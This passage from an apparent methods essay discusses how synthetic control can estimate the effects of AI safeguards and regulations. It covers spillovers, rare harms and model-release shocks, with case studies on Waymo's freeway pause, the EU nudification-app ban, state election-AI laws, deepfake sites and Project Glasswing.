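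The requirement rules out many donors. In Agarwal and colleagues' illustration, seven units on a ring have the right treatment, but only four also have the right neighbours. The number of donors needed grows with the number of hidden factors and neighbours. With two factors and two neighbours, A would generally need at least 2 × 3 = 6 suitable donors, so four regions are not enough.

With this method, a company can also test its rollout plan before collecting any outcomes. If all of A's neighbours start on the same day, no estimator can separate their effects. Agarwal and colleagues' design therefore groups regions so that no two in a group are neighbours or share a neighbour, and treats one group at a time. Each group's turn must last at least twice as many periods as there are hidden factors. If all four regions are linked, each needs its own turn, so with two hidden factors and monthly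 data, the whole sequence takes at least 16 months.

In that design, each group goes back to having no safeguard when its turn ends. A company may not want to remove a safeguard that works, but it can still vary exposure by giving neighbouring regions different start dates. The model also assumes that only current treatments matter, but people who learn a jailbreak while the safeguard is on still know it after the company switches it off. Finally, the model assumes that neighbours' contributions add up. If people displaced from A go to B only when C has the safeguard too, adding the separate effects of A and C will not predict their movement.

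## Whether the assumptions hold for AI safeguards across regions and companies

In the four-region example, the company could keep its safeguard out of B, C and D indefinitely, and every region had 40 incidents a month until a specific event changed that. These conditions are harder to meet with real AI products because companies replace their models every few months, many serious harms are rare, and a rule written for one region often ends up applying everywhere.

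### Short histories and rare harms

The usual argument for synthetic control assumes that each region's sensitivities stay the same throughout the data, but a company that replaces its model every three or four months will go through six to eight models in two years. A new model that can edit photographs, for example, gives people new ways to misuse it, and regions may take these up at different rates. The analyst can use only the months since the last big change, which leaves few points to match, or use all the data and match partly on misuse of models that have since been replaced. Either way, the analyst can reasonably check the match by fitting the weights to data from the older models and testing how well they predict the months under the most recent one, before the safeguard starts.

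Frequent releases can also help, because if the last five each affected the regions in the same proportions, the weights already account for a sixth that does the same.

The harm also has to be common enough for the safeguard's effect to be distinguishable from chance. Suppose each region has 100,000 users, incidents occur independently, and the safeguard prevents 10 of region A's 40 monthly incidents. With the usual weights, one month's estimate has a standard error of about 6.7 incidents from chance alone, so the effect reaches two standard errors after two months. For a harm a tenth as common, the same 25 percent reduction takes about 18 months to detect, and the company will have changed models several times by then. Real incidents cluster, because one person often causes several, so detection takes longer than these figures suggest.

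### A new model that the old weights cannot absorb

A release can bias the estimate even when the fit before the intervention is perfect. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks*, an October 2026 paper by the economist Rok Spruk, explains that this can happen when a shared shock stops moving with the other forces behind the outcome after the intervention, having moved with them until then. Spruk calls such a shock a silent factor, because the earlier data contain almost no information about how strongly each unit reacts to it.

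Suppose region A has two donors, E and F, and incidents rise by 2 a month in all three regions. In A and E, heavier use accounts for 1 of the 2 extra incidents and gradual model upgrades for the other. In F, where everyone uses an older free model, heavier use accounts for both. E and F each match A's past perfectly, so the analyst can't use the fit to choose between them and might give each a weight of one half. In the month the safeguard starts in A, the company also releases a much better model, which adds 12 incidents in each of A and E and none in F. The release raises synthetic A by only 6, so a safeguard that prevents 10 incidents seems to prevent 4.

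Spruk proves a general limit on this kind of error. For period $t$,

$$|\text{bias}_t| \le \kappa_t\, \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the typical size of the mismatch before the intervention, leaving out noise, and $\kappa_t$ is the leverage, which measures how far the shared factors have moved outside their earlier range. With a leverage of 14, an earlier mismatch of half an incident could become an error of up to 7.

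Spruk's own case is the tightening of sanctions on Iran in 2012. A synthetic Iran built mainly from Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and Kazakhstan closely tracked Iran's earlier output per head, but oil made up 7.3 percent of its economy against Iran's 22.9 percent. Oil prices had risen along with growth in the donor countries and then collapsed in 2014. Standard synthetic control puts the loss from sanctions at about 12 percent in 2012–15 and about 8 percent afterwards. The early loss remains after every adjustment for oil, but the later loss disappears. The main corrected estimate for 2018–24 is a gain, which Spruk doesn't believe. Leverage rose from about 3 in 2011 to 31 in 2024, so the long-run effect can't be determined from these comparators.

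The analyst can address this by measuring each region's exposure to the shock separately from its past outcomes. For a model release, exposure could be the share of users who will get the new model, recorded before the safeguard starts. If the shares are 60 percent in A and E and zero in F, synthetic A has only half of A's exposure, and the analyst can choose E alone. Adding exposure to the list of predictors isn't enough. When Spruk used the usual procedure to weight the predictors, oil got almost no weight because it hadn't helped to predict past outcomes.

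Matching on exposure is impossible if A is more exposed than every donor. This could easily happen if a company introduces its safeguard first in the region where people use its newest model most. Suppose 60 percent of users in A get the new model, no more than 40 percent do in any donor, and each percentage point adds 0.2 incidents. Any ordinary weighted average of the donors then understates the release's effect on A by at least 4 incidents.

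Spruk's correction for this case uses the donors to estimate how much each point of exposure adds, multiplies that by the exposure gap, and subtracts the result from the estimated effect. In the example with E and F, the gap is 30 points and each point adds 0.2 incidents, so the estimate moves from −4 to −10. In simulations with a true effect of −0.05 and a treated unit outside the donors' range, ordinary synthetic control was off by 0.159 on average and the corrected version by 0.003. When the treated unit also reacted to a hidden shock in a way its exposure didn't predict, the corrected version had an error of 0.046.

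The correction assumes that the safeguard does not affect the donors, and it can make the estimate worse if the safeguard does. If 4 displaced incidents go to E, perhaps because people move to wherever the new model is available, the analyst attributes them to the release. The estimate is then −6 without the correction and −14 with it. This is another reason to keep the two dates apart.

### Waymo's freeway pause

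On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, from offering driverless rides on the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a closed stretch of freeway on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The order covered only the two Californian areas, but the company stopped freeway rides in all five. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) has a misleading headline, since it quotes a spokesperson saying the company stopped the rides outside California voluntarily.

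Phoenix, Miami and Austin would have been the natural donors for a study of California's order. Leakage between regions seemed likely to be small, because a rider in San Francisco can't use a VPN to get around a local restriction. But the company itself decided to stop freeway rides in the other cities too, so they could no longer serve as untreated donors. Suppose that stopping these rides prevents one crash per million miles in every city. The crash rate then falls by the same amount everywhere, and comparing California with the three donor cities gives an estimated effect of zero.

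Waymo also operates in ten metropolitan areas that never had freeway rides. The pause removed no service there, so these areas could serve as donors for estimating its effect in the other five. Changes to the driving software would reach both groups and partly cancel out in the comparison, except for changes that matter only on freeways.

There is also little earlier data. Waymo first carried passengers on freeways in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). The company suspended these rides in May 2026 over construction zones and resumed them later in the year, which leaves less than twelve months of data, with a gap in the middle. California also acted just after a run of bad incidents, when some improvement was likely anyway.

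Few AI harms are as well recorded as driverless-car crashes, which companies report to the federal road-safety regulator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas from June 2025 to April 2026, when the cars ran three versions of the software. Dividing by its mileage estimates gives 7.1 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles together, 2.9 in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. A synthetic California matched only on the average crash rate would be about 58 percent Austin and 42 percent Phoenix. But Austin had only about seven crashes a month, so chance would typically shift synthetic California's monthly rate by about 2.3 crashes per million miles, a third of its level. These figures cover all roads, and freeway crashes would be fewer.

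Even a perfect estimate for Waymo's cars would not account for how passengers travelled instead. Some would have taken a slower Waymo through city streets and others would have driven. Waymo says its injury crash rate is 82 percent below that of human drivers. If that holds on freeways, the order could have reduced Waymo's crashes while increasing the total number of crashes.

### Predicting whether a rule will stay regional

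To predict whether a company will apply one region's rule everywhere, an analyst can check five conditions that Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, takes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. The region must have a large market, regulators able to enforce the rule and a preference for strict standards. The company must also be unable to escape the rule by moving the regulated activity, and running two versions must cost more than running one. Josephson put the chance of companies applying the rule everywhere at about 80 percent for Californian rules on training data and for rules like the EU's AI Act, and 20 percent for rules triggered by the computing power used in training. These estimates are one researcher's judgements and have no track record.

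The easiest condition to check before a rollout is how easily a company can run two versions. A company can easily show an age check in one region only, but a refusal trained into the model reaches every region that uses the model, which leaves no untreated donors from the first day. Waymo's freeway rides show the limits of this check. They are easy to switch off city by city, but a weakness in software that every car shares is a reason to stop them everywhere.

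### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban started in every member state at once, so no member state can be an untreated donor. An evaluation would have to compare the EU as a single unit with countries outside it.

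Visits to nudifier sites are one possible outcome to measure. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) cites Similarweb traffic figures for the largest sites in October, which had 6.3 million visits from the EU and more than 38 million worldwide. On the first morning of the ban, nine of the ten most-visited sites still opened in Germany and Italy. The tenth, which NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) describes as governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline. We can infer little about the ban's eventual effect from this, because regulators had not had time to fine anyone.

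Counting visits to only the ten largest sites would miss a lot. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that most of the harm from sexual deepfakes comes from small, often offshore sites. Users could move from the ten largest sites to the next hundred, and they can also run open models on their own computers. The analyst needs a longer list of sites, updated as new addresses appear and applied the same way in every country.

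Suitable donors are hard to find because other governments are acting on the same problem. Shultz and colleagues note that the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. If those rules also reduce visits to nudification sites, a synthetic EU that includes either country will make the ban look weaker than it is. Switzerland shares languages and probably websites with its neighbours, so the ban may affect it too. More distant countries without new rules may avoid both problems, but their visits before the ban may not match the EU's.

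The amendment containing the ban has been in force since July, so site owners and users had at least four months' notice. That notice may have lowered October's 6.3 million visits because some sites had already left the European market, or raised them because people were using the sites while they could. The analyst should end the pre-treatment period no later than June, and earlier if the likely outcome was public before then.

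Sites can comply by blocking European internet addresses. If all of them did, and 30 percent of the EU's October visits continued through VPNs, about 1.9 million visits would appear to come from outside the EU, adding 6 percent to the 32 million already there. If those visits were spread evenly across countries, they would exaggerate the ban's effect only slightly, but a small country with popular VPN servers could be useless as a donor.

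A site that closes worldwide produces the opposite error. If it had a tenth of the visits in every country, visits fall by a tenth in the EU and in every donor, so comparing percentage changes gives an estimated effect of zero. Most of the ban's benefit might come from such closures, and synthetic control would miss it.

Another rule that started on the same day requires providers of generative AI already on the EU market by August to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This probably matters little if the outcome is visits, but it matters more if the outcome is the number of fake images that platforms detect. Marked images are easier to find, so that number could rise while the harm falls.

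### State laws on AI in election campaigns

Twenty-six American states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that ban deceptive AI-generated election content or require campaigns to disclose it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) uses websites, emails and posts on X from 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025, and estimates with detection software how much of this content was AI-generated. Candidates in states with such laws did not use measurably less AI-generated content overall, though they used modestly less in federal races.

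This is weak evidence that the laws failed. They cover "materially deceptive" content, mostly in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, while the study measures all detectable AI content. If deceptive content made up 5 percent of that total, eliminating it entirely would lower the total by only 5 percent. The laws may also affect campaigns in other states. A consultant who works for campaigns in several states might follow the strictest law in all of them, which would shrink the difference between states. Gueorguieva and colleagues can't distinguish a law that changed nothing from one that changed campaigns both in its own state and elsewhere.

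### Companies as the units

Nearly all of these assumptions are harder to meet when the units are companies instead of regions. Only a few companies offer comparable general-purpose models, so there are few donors, and with five donors the placebo test can't give a p-value below 1/6. The company that adopts a safeguard first may also be the largest or the most capable, in which case no weighted average of its rivals can match it. Matching also requires incident counts that use the same definition across companies, which outsiders rarely have.

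Rivals also copy each other's safeguards. If a competitor adopts the same filter three months later, it can serve as an untreated comparison for at most three months. Users who meet a refusal can also switch within a minute to the most similar product, which is likely to have the largest weight in the synthetic control.

Companies that look separate may depend on the same software. Mantzarlis found nudification sites relying on Cloudflare and Google, and at least two that sent photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. A safeguard introduced by a shared supplier would change several donors on the same day.

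*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) applies synthetic control to online platforms. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. Within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, closed. The study follows three other sites over 48 weeks. On each site, the treated unit is the section for deepfakes and the donors are sections for other kinds of pornography, so the study doesn't need to find a comparable company.

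Deepfake activity stayed at or above the synthetic control on all three sites. On 4chan and one unnamed site, it rose after the two events, but on the other unnamed site, it had started rising earlier. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved between platforms and was not suppressed.

The data show that deepfake activity on these sites didn't fall, but they can't separate the effect of the law from that of MrDeepfakes closing so soon afterwards. If the law deterred 10 posts a week and the closure brought 25 new ones, the gap would be +15 and the law would seem to have done harm. Gains on three surviving sites also don't establish what happened to the total, which depends as well on how much activity ended with MrDeepfakes. The donor sections can't account for better image generators in 2025, which would have increased deepfakes without affecting most other genres and could also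 explain a rise that began before the vote. If regular users spent less time in the donor sections as they took up deepfakes, activity there fell and the estimated rise is too large.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. A natural evaluation would compare the members' security with that of similar organisations outside the programme.

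That comparison would leave out much of the benefit, because organisations use the same open-source code. Suppose a member and an outsider each have 100 serious flaws, 60 in shared libraries and 40 in their own code. The member uses the model to find and fix half of each kind, which leaves it with 50. The outsider installs the updated libraries and has 70 left. The comparison gives a reduction of 20, although the programme removed 50 flaws from the member and 30 from the outsider.

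If the outcome is break-ins, spillover can also bias the estimate in the other direction. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix and exploit it at organisations that haven't updated. They might also leave the members for easier targets. Either would raise break-ins among the donors and exaggerate the programme's benefit to members.

It helps to count flaws in private code separately from flaws in shared code. Fixes to an organisation's private code don't directly protect anyone else, and in this example comparing private flaws gives the right answer, a reduction of 20. For shared code, the analyst can use libraries as the units and compare those that members examined with those that nobody examined. Libraries often depend on one another, so the analyst should keep any linked to the examined ones out of the donor pool. In both comparisons, the search for flaws has to be equally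 thorough on both sides. Otherwise, the model's discoveries will make the members appear to have the worst software.

Anthropic also didn't choose the organisations at random, and if it favoured those that run widely used software, there may be no similar organisations outside the programme to compare them with.

### For and against using the method anyway

The alternatives to synthetic control are often worse. When the jailbreak coincided with the safeguard and 4 incidents moved to B, the true effect was −10. Synthetic control estimated −12, while a before-and-after comparison estimated +3. The analyst can also tell the direction of synthetic control's smaller error and roughly why it occurs. A simple comparison of regions with and without a rule includes every long-standing difference between them in the rule's estimated effect.

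Bounds can also be enough for a decision. A company may only need to know whether a safeguard prevents at least 5 incidents. If spillovers can't have raised synthetic A by more than 7, an estimate of −12 implies a true reduction of at least 5. For Change.org's writing tool, the finding that petitions got longer held up because no plausible spillover was large enough to explain it.

One argument against relying on synthetic control here is that companies can benefit from its errors. When a safeguard displaces harm to the donors, it looks more effective than it is, and the company responsible usually holds the data and chooses the donors. A regulator who sees one precise figure and a close fit before the safeguard was introduced has little reason to suspect a problem. After a company-wide change, the error is more likely to hide a benefit, so a regulator might repeal a rule that works.

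A company can randomise the safeguard among accounts instead of comparing regions, which is a better design when one person's misuse doesn't affect other users.

The case for synthetic control seems stronger when a single company introduces a safeguard in some of its regions, has a long record and can trace its accounts. It is usually weak when the units are companies, and an analyst should then report at most a range. The table assumes that the safeguard is meant to reduce harm and that no donor has a negative weight.

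| Type of rollout | Likely spillover | Error in the estimated benefit | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in one region, applied by internet address | Users appear in other regions through VPNs | Too large | Count by home region; drop or correct the regions that receive the traffic |
| Safeguard that prompts a widely shared workaround | Harm rises in every region | Too large | Bounds, with a forecast for the most predictable region |
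| Regional order that the company applies everywhere, as with Waymo | Donors get the same treatment | Too small, often near zero | Places that never had the restricted feature; otherwise forecasts |
| Regional ban on many small providers, as in the EU | VPN visits raise the donors' figures; worldwide closures lower them | Either direction | Distant donors without new rules, data by home location, and bounds |
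| Rule or shock that reaches one kind of content on a whole platform | Users move between sites and between sections | Either direction | Other sections as donors, plus a count across all sites |
| Safeguard at one company only | Users move to rivals | Too large | Inclusive correction if some company is clean; otherwise bounds and a market-wide count |
| Defensive tool for selected organisations, as in Project Glasswing | Shared fixes protect outsiders; attackers may turn to them | Too small for flaws, either direction for break-ins | Separate private from shared code, with libraries as units for the shared part |
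| Safeguard that starts with a new model | None needed: regions react differently to the model | Either direction | Separate the dates, or match donors on exposure to the model |
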